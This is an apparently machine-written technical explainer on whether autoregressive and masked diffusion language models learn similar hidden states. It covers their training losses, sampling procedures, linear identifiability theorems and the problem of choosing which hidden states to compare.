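# Do discrete diffusion and autoregressive language models learn the same internal representations?

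## How autoregressive and masked diffusion language models work

An autoregressive language model generates text from left to right, predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A discrete diffusion language model is trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the visible tokens on either side. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. Most language models in use are autoregressive, but since 2025 diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have come close to autoregressive models of the same size on many benchmarks.

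Representational alignment is the degree to which two models arrange the same inputs similarly in their internal vectors. It is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. The most direct way to test it between autoregressive and masked diffusion models, which learn language differently, is to compare their vectors for the same text, but few researchers have done this. More often, researchers measure how some quantity changes from layer to layer inside each model and then compare the two curves. This is weaker evidence, because two models can produce curves of the same shape from quite different vectors.

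Both kinds of model are usually transformers, so a comparison between them varies the training objective and attention mask rather than the whole architecture. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind with the same transformer design, at sizes from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Apart from the hidden tokens in the diffusion models' input, the two differences they list are which positions can attend to which and which tokens the model has to predict.

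### Tokens, hidden states and attention masks

A transformer looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its input, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector at each position. A token's hidden state is the vector at its position after a given layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes it as a summary of the token and its context. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, has 32 layers, so each token has 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

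After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state $h$ and a learned vector $W_y$ for each vocabulary entry $y$. The result, $h^\top W_y$, is that entry's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In the attention step, position $i$ computes a weight for each position $j$ and takes in a weighted sum of what those positions offer. The attention mask determines which $j$ can take part. A causal mask admits only $j \le i$, the token itself and everything to its left. Bidirectional attention admits every position. (The attention mask is a rule about positions. The mask symbol in a diffusion model is a token that stands in for a hidden word. The two have only the name in common.)

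If each word in "The key opened the old door" is one token, a causal mask makes the hidden state at "key" depend only on "The key". That state would be the same vector at every layer if the sentence were "The key changed to D minor". A bidirectional model can use the later words to distinguish the two meanings at the position of "key", whereas a causal model can distinguish them only in the hidden states of later words.

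### The two training losses

For a text of $L$ tokens, the autoregressive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i=2}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$ and $p_\theta$ for the model's probability. The loss is small when the model gave each true next token a high probability.

The masked diffusion loss takes a few more steps. Training draws a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by the mask symbol M. This $t$ sets the mask ratio, the fraction of tokens hidden in one forward pass. The model receives the damaged text $x_t$ and outputs a prediction for every hidden token at once. In the form that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used to train LLaDA, the loss is

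$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in H} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden positions, $x^i$ is the true token at position $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training texts, values of $t$ and draws of which tokens to hide. Positions that stayed visible add nothing to the loss.

Suppose $t$ comes out at one half and the draw happens to hide three of the six words, written here as □.

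| Token | Autoregressive model predicts it from | Diffusion model predicts it from |
|---|---|---|
| The | nothing (no loss term) | visible, no loss term |
| key | The | The □ opened □ □ door |
| opened | The key | visible, no loss term |
| the | The key opened | The □ opened □ □ door |
| old | The key opened the | The □ opened □ □ door |
| door | The key opened the old | visible, no loss term |

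The autoregressive model makes five predictions in one pass, each from a different amount of text, while the diffusion model makes three, all from the same partly masked sentence. If the diffusion model gives the correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative logarithms add up to about 3.22, and multiplying by $1/t = 2$ gives a loss of 6.44. The next time this sentence appears in training, a new random draw will choose which words to mask, and it may mask only one or all six.

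The factor $1/t$ compensates for the number of hidden tokens. A draw hides $tL$ tokens on average, so after weighting, every mask ratio contributes about as much as $L$ tokens would. The weighting also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, which an autoregressive model computes exactly. Nie and colleagues consider this bound the difference between LLaDA and BERT-style masked language models, which hide a fixed share of tokens and do not define a distribution over whole texts. The two approaches are still closely related. Sahoo, Arriola and colleagues showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the diffusion objective is a weighted average of BERT-style losses at different mask ratios. The diffusion objective is also equivalent to predicting tokens one at a time in a random order.

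The training objective limits the choice of attention mask. Next-token prediction on uncorrupted text needs a causal mask, because otherwise the model could copy the next token from its input. Masked prediction works with either causal or bidirectional attention, because the tokens to be predicted are missing from the input. Most diffusion models use bidirectional attention, but Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built, combines the masked objective with attention that is causal from block to block.

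Loss values also cannot show how similar two models are. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The best validation losses were 1.589 for the autoregressive model and 3.412 for the diffusion model, but Vicentino warns against interpreting the gap because the two losses measure different tasks. The diffusion loss also omits the $1/t$ weight. The two models differ in size as well as in objective and attention. The diffusion model has 31.6% more parameters, which Vicentino attributes mainly to a module that feeds in the noise level $t$. LLaDA has no such module. It does not need $t$ as an input because the best guess for a hidden token depends only on the visible tokens.

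### Generation by repeated unmasking

An autoregressive model generates text by choosing the next token, appending it to the sequence and running again. Earlier hidden states never change, so software can store the attention data from earlier positions and reuse it.

A masked diffusion model starts from a prompt followed by a row of mask symbols. At each denoising step, one forward pass predicts every hidden token, the sampler keeps some of the predictions, and it masks the rest again. In LLaDA's procedure, a step from mask ratio $t$ down to $s$ re-masks a share $s/t$ of the new predictions. For a six-token answer in three steps:

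1. The ratio falls from 1 to 2/3. The model predicts all six tokens, and the sampler keeps two.
2. The ratio falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The model predicts the remaining four, and the sampler keeps two of those.
3. The ratio falls from 1/3 to 0. The model predicts the last two, and both stay.

With bidirectional attention, each newly filled token can change the hidden states at every other position, including positions filled in earlier steps. A token in a diffusion model therefore has a hidden state for each layer at each step.

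In theory the sampler should choose at random which predictions to re-mask, but in practice it works better to keep the ones the model is most confident about. Nie and colleagues found that this raised the base LLaDA-8B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.3% to 64.7%. But the same rule lowered the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 72.0% to 12.9%. Its fine-tuning data contained many end-of-text symbols as padding, so keeping the most confident predictions filled its answers with these symbols. Splitting the answer into blocks and finishing them from left to right raised accuracy to 73.8%. So a diffusion model that could generate text in any order may, in ordinary use, generate it roughly from left to right.

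Filling several positions in one step can produce tokens that don't fit together, because the sampler draws them independently of one another (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). Given "The □ opened the □", a model might assign equal probability to "key … door" and "knife … parcel" and still produce "The key opened the parcel". Using more steps reduces this risk but takes more time.

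### Masked, uniform and continuous diffusion

Masked diffusion replaces words with a mask symbol, while uniform diffusion replaces them with random words from the vocabulary. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, uses uniform diffusion. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), generation begins with up to 256 random tokens. Each step keeps the predictions the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random tokens, until the noise has turned into text.

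Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives error correction as the reason for the choice. A standard masked sampler cannot change a word once it has replaced a mask symbol, whereas a uniform sampler can replace a word that no longer fits. The input embeddings also differ, which matters when comparing hidden states. A masked position always starts from the same uninformative embedding, which signals that a word is missing, while a position with a random word starts from a misleading embedding that nothing marks as noise.

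Continuous diffusion, which adds numerical noise to the embeddings rather than swapping tokens, is a separate family and falls outside the comparison here.

### Native and converted models

Five diffusion models recur in this research. A native diffusion model is trained from random weights, while a converted one starts from the weights of a trained autoregressive model and is then trained further with the diffusion objective.

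| Diffusion model | Kind | Starting weights | Autoregressive counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | native | random | Llama 3 8B |
| Dream-7B | converted | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DiffuLLaMA | converted | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| MDLM | native | random | small models of GPT-2's class |
| SEDD | native | random | GPT-2 |

The two small models, SEDD and MDLM, came first. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023) introduced SEDD in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* and trained it with a loss called score entropy. SEDD learns how much more probable the text would become if one token changed into another, rather than predicting the hidden token directly. MDLM, from Sahoo and colleagues, returned to plain masked prediction. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, came within 15 to 25% of that of autoregressive models.

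LLaDA-8B scaled masked diffusion training up to 2.3 trillion tokens of text. It is usually compared with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers and the same width, and scores almost the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (65.4 against LLaDA's 65.9). But Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of different text with a different tokenizer, and the two models' attention and feed-forward blocks differ in shape. The training objective is therefore only one possible cause of any difference between their hidden states. Nie and colleagues also trained a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model with identical architecture and data, but only at 1.5 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing power to repeat the comparison at 8 billion.

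Researchers convert autoregressive models into diffusion models largely to save the compute needed to train a diffusion model from scratch. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier scaling studies which found that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times the compute of autoregressive training to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues object that a diffusion model optimises only a bound on the likelihood, and that likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on tasks. *UNIFUSION* (2026) points out that starting from random weights also discards the knowledge of language already stored in autoregressive models. In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) converted GPT-2 and Llama 2 into DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA.

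Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *Dream 7B* the same way, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They kept Qwen's configuration and its method of predicting each token from the hidden state one position to the left. They trained Dream on a further 580 billion tokens, about a quarter of LLaDA's total. The conversion changed what the model can do. Dream scores a little lower than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU (69.5 against 71.9) but far higher on Sudoku puzzles (81.0 against 21.0).

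*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares Dream with Qwen2.5 and LLaDA with Llama 3. Dream and Qwen2.5 have the same architecture, but Dream was initialized with Qwen2.5's weights, which may explain any similarity between them. LLaDA did not start from Llama 3's weights, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of diffusion training.

### Diffusion language models in late 2026

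Autoregressive models still dominate, but diffusion models have moved from small research systems to releases by large companies. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-billion-parameter model from Ant Group. It was converted from an autoregressive model, unlike LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch. Some newer models are still trained from scratch. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces one of these, the 8-billion-parameter iLLaDA, which outperforms LLaDA and Dream on average. NVIDIA has also released a Nemotron Diffusion model.

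DiffusionGemma is also a conversion, fine-tuned from Google's autoregressive Gemma 4. It has 26 billion parameters, with about 4 billion active per token. Google calls it experimental and promotes it mainly for speed. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* reports up to four times faster generation, and more than 1,000 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100. The gain is for a single user, since autoregressive models already use the hardware well when they serve many people at once. According to Google, DiffusionGemma uses one set of weights to process the prompt under a causal mask, as an autoregressive model does, and then to denoise each block of 256 tokens with bidirectional attention.

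## Why different training objectives could produce the same representations

The autoregressive and masked diffusion losses both score token predictions, not hidden states. There is still a mathematical argument that they should lead to closely related hidden states, at least in the last layer. First, a diffusion model learns every prediction that an autoregressive model learns, along with many others, so a perfect model of each kind would assign the same probabilities to the next token. Second, if two models assign the same probabilities and compute them from their last hidden states in the usual way, those hidden states can differ only by a linear map. Both steps rest on theorems, but real models do not meet all of the conditions.

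### Left-to-right prediction as one order among many

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is a product of single-token predictions, and the product can run in any order. For three tokens, two of the six possible orders are

$$p(x^1)\,p(x^2 \mid x^1)\,p(x^3 \mid x^1, x^2) \;=\; p(x^3)\,p(x^1 \mid x^3)\,p(x^2 \mid x^1, x^3).$$

An autoregressive model learns only the three factors on the left. An any-order autoregressive model learns the factors for every order with a single network. Its training draws a random order $\pi$ and minimises

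$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{any}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\big(x^{\pi(k)} \mid x^{\pi(1)}, \dots, x^{\pi(k-1)}\big)\right].$$

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie et al., 2024) proves that this loss is equivalent to the masked diffusion loss if the network does not take the noise level $t$ as an input.

One way to check this is to compare how much weight each loss gives to a single prediction. Suppose $k$ of the $L$ tokens are hidden and the model has to predict one of them, token $i$. Diffusion training hides exactly those $k$ tokens with probability $t^k(1-t)^{L-k}$ and multiplies the loss by $1/t$. Averaged over $t$, the weight is

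$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t^k (1-t)^{L-k}\, dt = \frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!}.$$

Random-order training includes the same prediction whenever the order puts the $L-k$ visible tokens first, then token $i$, then the other $k-1$ hidden tokens. There are $(L-k)!\,(k-1)!$ such orders out of $L!$, which is the same fraction.

Different orders share many of their factors, so there are fewer distinct predictions than the number of orders suggests. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2022) gives the count as $n \cdot 2^{n-1}$ for $n$ tokens, because there are $n$ choices of token to predict and each of the other $n-1$ tokens is either visible or hidden. With three tokens, there are 12 predictions: three with no other token visible, six with one visible and three with both visible.

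| Tokens in the text | Predictions an autoregressive model learns | Predictions a diffusion model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 192 |
| 20 | 20 | 10,485,760 |

(The count includes predicting the first token from nothing, which the autoregressive loss often leaves out.)

Ou and colleagues also showed that a perfectly trained masked diffusion model gives, at each hidden position, the true distribution of the missing token given the visible ones, whatever the noise level. The same is true of SEDD, because each probability ratio it learns is this conditional probability times a factor that depends only on the noise level. So if the visible tokens are the first few words of a text, a perfect diffusion model's prediction at the next position should match a perfect autoregressive model's.

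In practice, diffusion models are rarely trained to predict a token from exactly the tokens before it. In a 20-token text, only about one in 1.8 million random orders has the model predict the eleventh token from exactly the first ten. Generation from a prompt starts with such a prefix, so a diffusion model that handles prompts well has mostly generalised from other mask patterns.

The orders are equally likely because every position follows the same masking schedule. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025) gave each position its own schedule and proved that the loss becomes an average over orders, with weights set by the schedules. In the limit where later positions always become masked before earlier ones, only the left-to-right order remains. Garg and colleagues had small networks learn the schedules on tabular data,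 which lowered the validation loss on four of six datasets but hardly improved the generated tables. They have not tested the method on text.

Shih and colleagues argue that a network of limited size may also fit each prediction less well when it has to learn so many, because the different orders describe the same distribution redundantly. When they trained on a smaller set of predictions that could still answer any query, likelihoods improved on text, images and tables. The predictions may also contradict one another, because multiplying them in two different orders can give two probabilities for the same text. The diffusion loss is therefore an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. *DUEL* (2026) explains that the bound comes from Jensen's inequality and is exact only when every order gives the text the same probability.

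But learning to predict tokens in many orders helps when data is scarce. With 100 million distinct tokens, Prabhudesai and colleagues got their best diffusion loss after 500 passes through the data and their best autoregressive loss after 50. They attribute the difference to the variety of orders, which works like data augmentation. Both findings suggest that two finite models trained on the same text will probably differ even on the predictions they are both trained to make.

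### From equal predictions to linearly related hidden states

The second step comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Let $f(x)$ be the last hidden state for a context $x$, and $g(y)$ the output vector for a token $y$ (earlier written $h$ and $W_y$), so that

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

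Suppose models A and B give the same $p(y \mid x)$ for every context and every token.

1. Pick a reference token $y_0$ and divide $p(y \mid x)$ by $p(y_0 \mid x)$. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$.
2. The two models have equal ratios, so $f_A(x) \cdot \big(g_A(y) - g_A(y_0)\big) = f_B(x) \cdot \big(g_B(y) - g_B(y_0)\big)$.
3. If the hidden states have $m$ numbers each, choose $m$ different tokens $y$ and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices, $G_A$ and $G_B$. Then $G_A f_A(x) = G_B f_B(x)$.
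4. If both matrices are invertible, $f_A(x) = G_A^{-1} G_B\, f_B(x)$.

The matrix $G_A^{-1} G_B$ does not depend on $x$, so one linear map converts B's last hidden state into A's for every context. Roeder and colleagues call this property linear identifiability.

The matrices are invertible only if the output vectors are varied enough to span all $m$ dimensions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least $m+1$ tokens. Language models easily have that many. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has hidden states of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

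A toy example shows what the map preserves. Models A and B have two-number hidden states and a three-word vocabulary. The output vectors for "door", "lock" and "box" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) in model A, and (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in model B.

| Context | door | lock | box | State in A | State in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key opened the | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| The burglar picked the | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

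Both models give the probabilities shown. In any context, the first number in A's state is the same as in B's, and the second is the sum of B's two numbers. But the states for the two contexts are about 63 degrees apart in A and 117 degrees apart in B. If a linear classifier can read something from one model's states, another linear classifier can read it from the other's. Distances and angles between states may differ, however, so a similarity measure based on them could score two models with identical predictions as different.

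Researchers disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, state that it holds only when architectures, objectives and data match. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, require only the same vocabulary and width, and allow the layers underneath to differ. The proof supports the second reading because it does not depend on how a network computes $f(x)$. Comparing models across training objectives relies on this reading, and Roeder and colleagues themselves include BERT, which predicts masked words, in the same family as GPT-2.

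In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result that requires neither equal widths nor the diversity condition. In this version, the linear map relates only the parts of the hidden states that affect the predictions, and the rest can be anything. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

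The theorem can be applied to a diffusion model by giving the model a prefix followed only by mask symbols. In a model such as LLaDA, $f(x)$ is then the last hidden state at the first masked position, where the model predicts the next token. If that prediction equals the autoregressive model's for every prefix, one linear map relates the two sets of states.

Few existing pairs of models meet these conditions. LLaDA-8B and Llama 3 8B use different tokenizers, so they predict different units. Dream inherited its weights from Qwen2.5, which could explain a match between the two without any theorem. The closest fit is a pair trained from scratch with the same architecture and tokenizer, like those of Prabhudesai and colleagues.

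### The layers below the last

The derivation works backwards from the output probabilities, through a single dot product, to the last hidden state. It cannot go further back because many different computations in the earlier layers can produce that same state. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

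Experiments on autoregressive models show a similar divide. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how strongly each pair of models' hidden states correlated after the best linear transformation. The correlation was much higher in the last layer than in the three earlier layers they tested. The four models have different widths, so the original theorem does not strictly cover them, but the result is consistent with its prediction.

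Gorbett and Jana fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from one model's final hidden states to another's, then used the second model's output layer to produce answers. With Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states and Llama 3 8B's output layer, they got 68 of 100 MMLU questions right, against 70 for Qwen2.5-7B alone. With Llama's hidden states and Qwen's output layer, they got 48 right, against 58 for Llama 3 8B alone. The maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share the geometry of their outputs, but that this is not evidence of shared reasoning.

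If the last layers of autoregressive and diffusion models matched, that would be weak evidence that the models process language in the same way, since similar predictions might be enough to produce the match. A match in the middle layers would be more informative, because no known theorem requires one.

### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent hidden states. In general they do not, if "nearly equal" means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map relates their last hidden states.

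One construction starts with a model whose hidden states form a cluster for each correct answer, near that answer's output vector. A second model has the same clusters and output vectors, but shuffled so that different answers are neighbours. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both models more certain of the same correct answers, so their predictions converge while the clusters stay where they were. In a simulation, the KL divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the vectors grew. The mean correlation between the two sets of hidden states, after the best linear transformation, stayed at about 0.001 or below, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

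This can happen because the derivation uses ratios between $m+1$ tokens, and after most prefixes nearly all of those tokens are very unlikely. If one model gives an absurd next word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds only about six millionths of a nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) to the KL divergence. But it changes the log-ratio in step 1 by 6.9, and the hidden states have to account for that difference. Training on real text does little to make a model get such ratios right.

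The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues shows what kind of closeness would be enough. If two models' logits are close on average, their last hidden states are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no token's probability falls below some floor $\tau$, and the guarantee is weak:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the multiplier about 23 million. Real models assign far smaller probabilities, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in practice.

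Nielsen and colleagues also found the effect in image classifiers, by training students to imitate a teacher on pictures of birds. Students that minimised KL divergence named the class correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. But a linear classifier could identify an annotated attribute, such as crest colour, from their hidden states only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 72 to 75% for students that matched the teacher's logits instead. These models had ten-dimensional hidden states, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with large language models.

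The shuffled clusters were constructed deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces dissimilar states. Separately trained networks are often more alike than the bounds guarantee. In the 2025 paper's experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. The 2026 paper suggests that the early phase of training may also lead models to similar solutions. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a broader conjecture that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. These are empirical claims that identifiability does not establish.

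There is also some evidence that the two kinds of model are not especially close on the predictions they share. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small autoregressive and diffusion models with the same architecture on the same data, then measured how much repeating a sequence of random tokens helped each model predict a token. When they hid the four tokens to the right of the target, the two-layer diffusion model gained 2.23 nats from the repetition and the autoregressive model gained 3.46. This suggests that the diffusion model made less use of the context on the left, although it could still see text further to the right, so this is not an exact test of prediction from prefixes.

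### Contexts that only a diffusion model handles

In a six-token text, 186 of the diffusion model's 192 predictions have no autoregressive counterpart. For example, the diffusion model can use "door" to predict "old" in "The key opened the □ door". The linear map derived from the prefixes still applies to the diffusion model's state in this context, because the model uses the same output vectors in every context. But the autoregressive model has no state for this context to compare with the result.

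Some of these extra predictions also require different computation. If a text contains a problem, its working and its answer, an autoregressive model predicts the answer with the working visible, but a diffusion model sometimes has to predict it in a single forward pass with the working hidden. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, proved that a model that gets every such prediction right and unmasks positions at random can compute only what a single transformer pass can. In their analysis, that excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. A diffusion model trained on text with problems beyond this limit must therefore get some predictions wrong. Training on those predictions may shape its middle layers in ways that autoregressive training would not.

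The theorem also does not cover visible tokens. They add nothing to the diffusion loss, so the objective does not determine what the model should output at those positions, but an autoregressive model is trained to predict the next token from its state at each visible token.

Finally, a prefix followed by mask symbols contains more information than the prefix alone. As Svete and Sabharwal describe, masked diffusion starts from a string of a length chosen in advance, while an autoregressive model ends a text by producing an end-of-string symbol. If the input is "The key opened the □" and the text ends there, the missing word is probably a noun. With two masks, "old" becomes plausible. The autoregressive model does not know how many words remain, so it has to average over the possibilities:

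$$p(y \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_{n} p(n \mid \text{prefix})\; p(y \mid \text{prefix},\, n \text{ tokens remain}).$$

Even two perfect models would then make different predictions. How much they differ depends on how the developers prepare the training text. If they cut long documents into windows of equal length, the masks reveal how much of the window is left, which has little to do with where the document ends. If each training example is a complete short text, the masks reveal its exact length.

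Diffusion models use the number of masks in their input. Catruna and Radoi found that after the first attention layer, a linear probe could recover the fraction of the input that was masked from the hidden state at a single position. When they changed that part of the state, the model became more or less certain of its predictions. So the number of masks after a prefix can change the model's predictions, and therefore its last hidden states. The autoregressive model has only one state for that prefix, and no invertible linear map can match that state to all of the diffusion model's different states.

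## Choosing which hidden states to compare

To compare two models, a researcher has to pair each hidden state in one with a hidden state in the other. This is simple for two autoregressive models with the same tokenizer, because states at the same position depend on the same words and serve the same prediction. For an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, "the hidden state for this word" can mean several different vectors. In "The key opened the old door", there are four candidates for the word "old":

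| Hidden state | Words it depends on | Word it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, at the "the" before "old" | The key opened the | old |
| Autoregressive, at "old" | The key opened the old | door |
| Diffusion, at "old" when masked | The key opened the □ door | old |
| Diffusion, at "old" when visible | The key opened the old door | none |

No two of these states match in both columns, so a low similarity score may only mean that the two states had different information or different tasks.

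The problem predates large diffusion models. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a left-to-right model and a BERT-style masked model with the same data, architecture and initial weights. They ran 5,000 sentences through both and compared the states at each token with PWCCA, a correlation-based score that is highest when a linear map relates the two sets of vectors. The states differed much more between objectives than between random seeds. But they pointed out that the masked model uses the whole sentence and reconstructs the current token, while the left-to-right model uses only earlier words and predicts the next token. A translation encoder, which also uses the whole sentence and has no next token to predict, was closer to the masked model. The gap may therefore come as much from comparing states at the same token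 as from what the models learned.

### Four ways to pair the states

| Pairing | Autoregressive state | Diffusion state | Held fixed | Still different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | at "old" | at "old", nothing masked | input word, words to the left | words to the right, task |
| Same prediction | at the preceding "the" | at □ in "The key opened the □ door" | predicted word, words to the left | "door", input at the position |
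| Future masked | at the preceding "the" | at the first □ in "The key opened the □ □" | predicted word, all visible words | input at the position, number of masks |
| Average over positions | mean of all six | mean of all six | the text | mix of contexts and tasks |

With clean text, both models start from an embedding of "old", so their early layers may look alike simply because the input is the same. Later layers reflect the models' different training tasks. Voita and colleagues estimated how much information each state kept about its own input token. In the left-to-right model it fell from layer to layer, while in the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. A diffusion model might not show this recovery, because its loss excludes visible tokens. BERT-style training leaves some of the tokens to be predicted unchanged in the input, so the model also learns to output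 visible words.

The last token of a text is the only position where the states in both models depend on the same words. Comparisons of language models often use this position. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, measures similarity between 14 models at the last input token. But an autoregressive model can use the whole text only at this position, while a diffusion model can use it at every position and may not gather information about the text at the last one in particular.

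Pairing states by their prediction causes the opposite problem in the early layers. The autoregressive state starts from the embedding of "the" and the diffusion state from the mask symbol's fixed embedding, so their similarity there is almost certain to be low. Comparing states on clean text therefore favours high similarity in early layers, while pairing them by prediction favours it in late layers, and a curve of similarity against depth can slope either way depending on the pairing.

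Masking the future removes the clue that "door" gives the diffusion model. The argument for a linear map between last hidden states calls for this pairing, but the diffusion model's hidden state depends on how many masks follow the prefix. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that adding mask symbols to the prompt significantly lowered LLaDA's performance, while Dream was more robust. The paper suggests that masks affect Dream less because it started from an autoregressive model. If so, a long row of masks could make LLaDA look less like Llama 3 than a short row would, but have much less effect on the comparison of Dream with Qwen2.5.

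Some converted models suit this pairing better. The models in *Efficient-DLM* (Fu, Whalen et al., 2025) attend in both directions within a block of tokens but only backwards between blocks. During training, they predict each block from unmasked earlier blocks. When a whole block is masked, the state at its first position depends on the same visible words as the autoregressive model's state one position earlier, and the number of masks always equals the block size. The model also receives this kind of input whenever it starts a new block.

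Averaging hidden states over all positions avoids having to choose one position, and it works even if the tokenizers differ. But the autoregressive average includes the state at "The", which depends only on that word, while all six diffusion states depend on the whole sentence. If part of the sentence is masked, the average also mixes predictions of missing words with representations of visible ones. Wang and colleagues train separate sparse autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions to avoid this mixing.

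*Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a fifth pairing to train a model. It gives clean text to a frozen autoregressive model and masked text to a diffusion model converted from it, then trains the diffusion model to make its states more similar to the frozen model's at the same layer and position. The main text applies this loss at every position, but the appendix restricts it to masked ones. If "old" is masked, the autoregressive state at that position includes information about "old", while the diffusion state is computed without seeing the word. This difference can be useful in training because it pushes the diffusion model to infer the missing word. But if the pairing were used to measure similarity, the score would depend on how well the diffusion model guessed the word as well as on how similar the two models' representations are.

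### The one-position output shift

LLaDA predicts a masked token from the hidden state at that token's position, whereas Dream, like Qwen2.5, uses the state one position to the left. Ye and colleagues kept this shift when converting Qwen2.5 into Dream to avoid disrupting what Qwen2.5 had already learned. In "The key opened the □ door", LLaDA predicts "old" from the state at □, and Dream predicts it from the state at the preceding "the".

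This makes Dream easier to compare with Qwen2.5, the model it was initialized from. At that "the", both models have the same input word, the same position number and the same word to predict. If "door" is masked too, the masks are the only difference between their inputs. LLaDA and Llama 3 have no such pair of states, so Dream could score higher against Qwen2.5 than LLaDA does against Llama 3 partly because the pairing is better, and not only because Dream inherited Qwen2.5's weights.

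The shift also changes which states have a prediction to make. Dream's state at position $i$ contributes to the training loss only if token $i+1$ is masked. Suppose 40% of tokens are masked independently:

| Token at the position | Next token | Share of positions | Dream's state has a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 16% | yes |
| masked | visible | 24% | no |
| visible | masked | 24% | yes |
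| visible | visible | 36% | no |

A researcher who selects Dream's states at masked positions, as one would for LLaDA, gets a set in which 60% have no training target.

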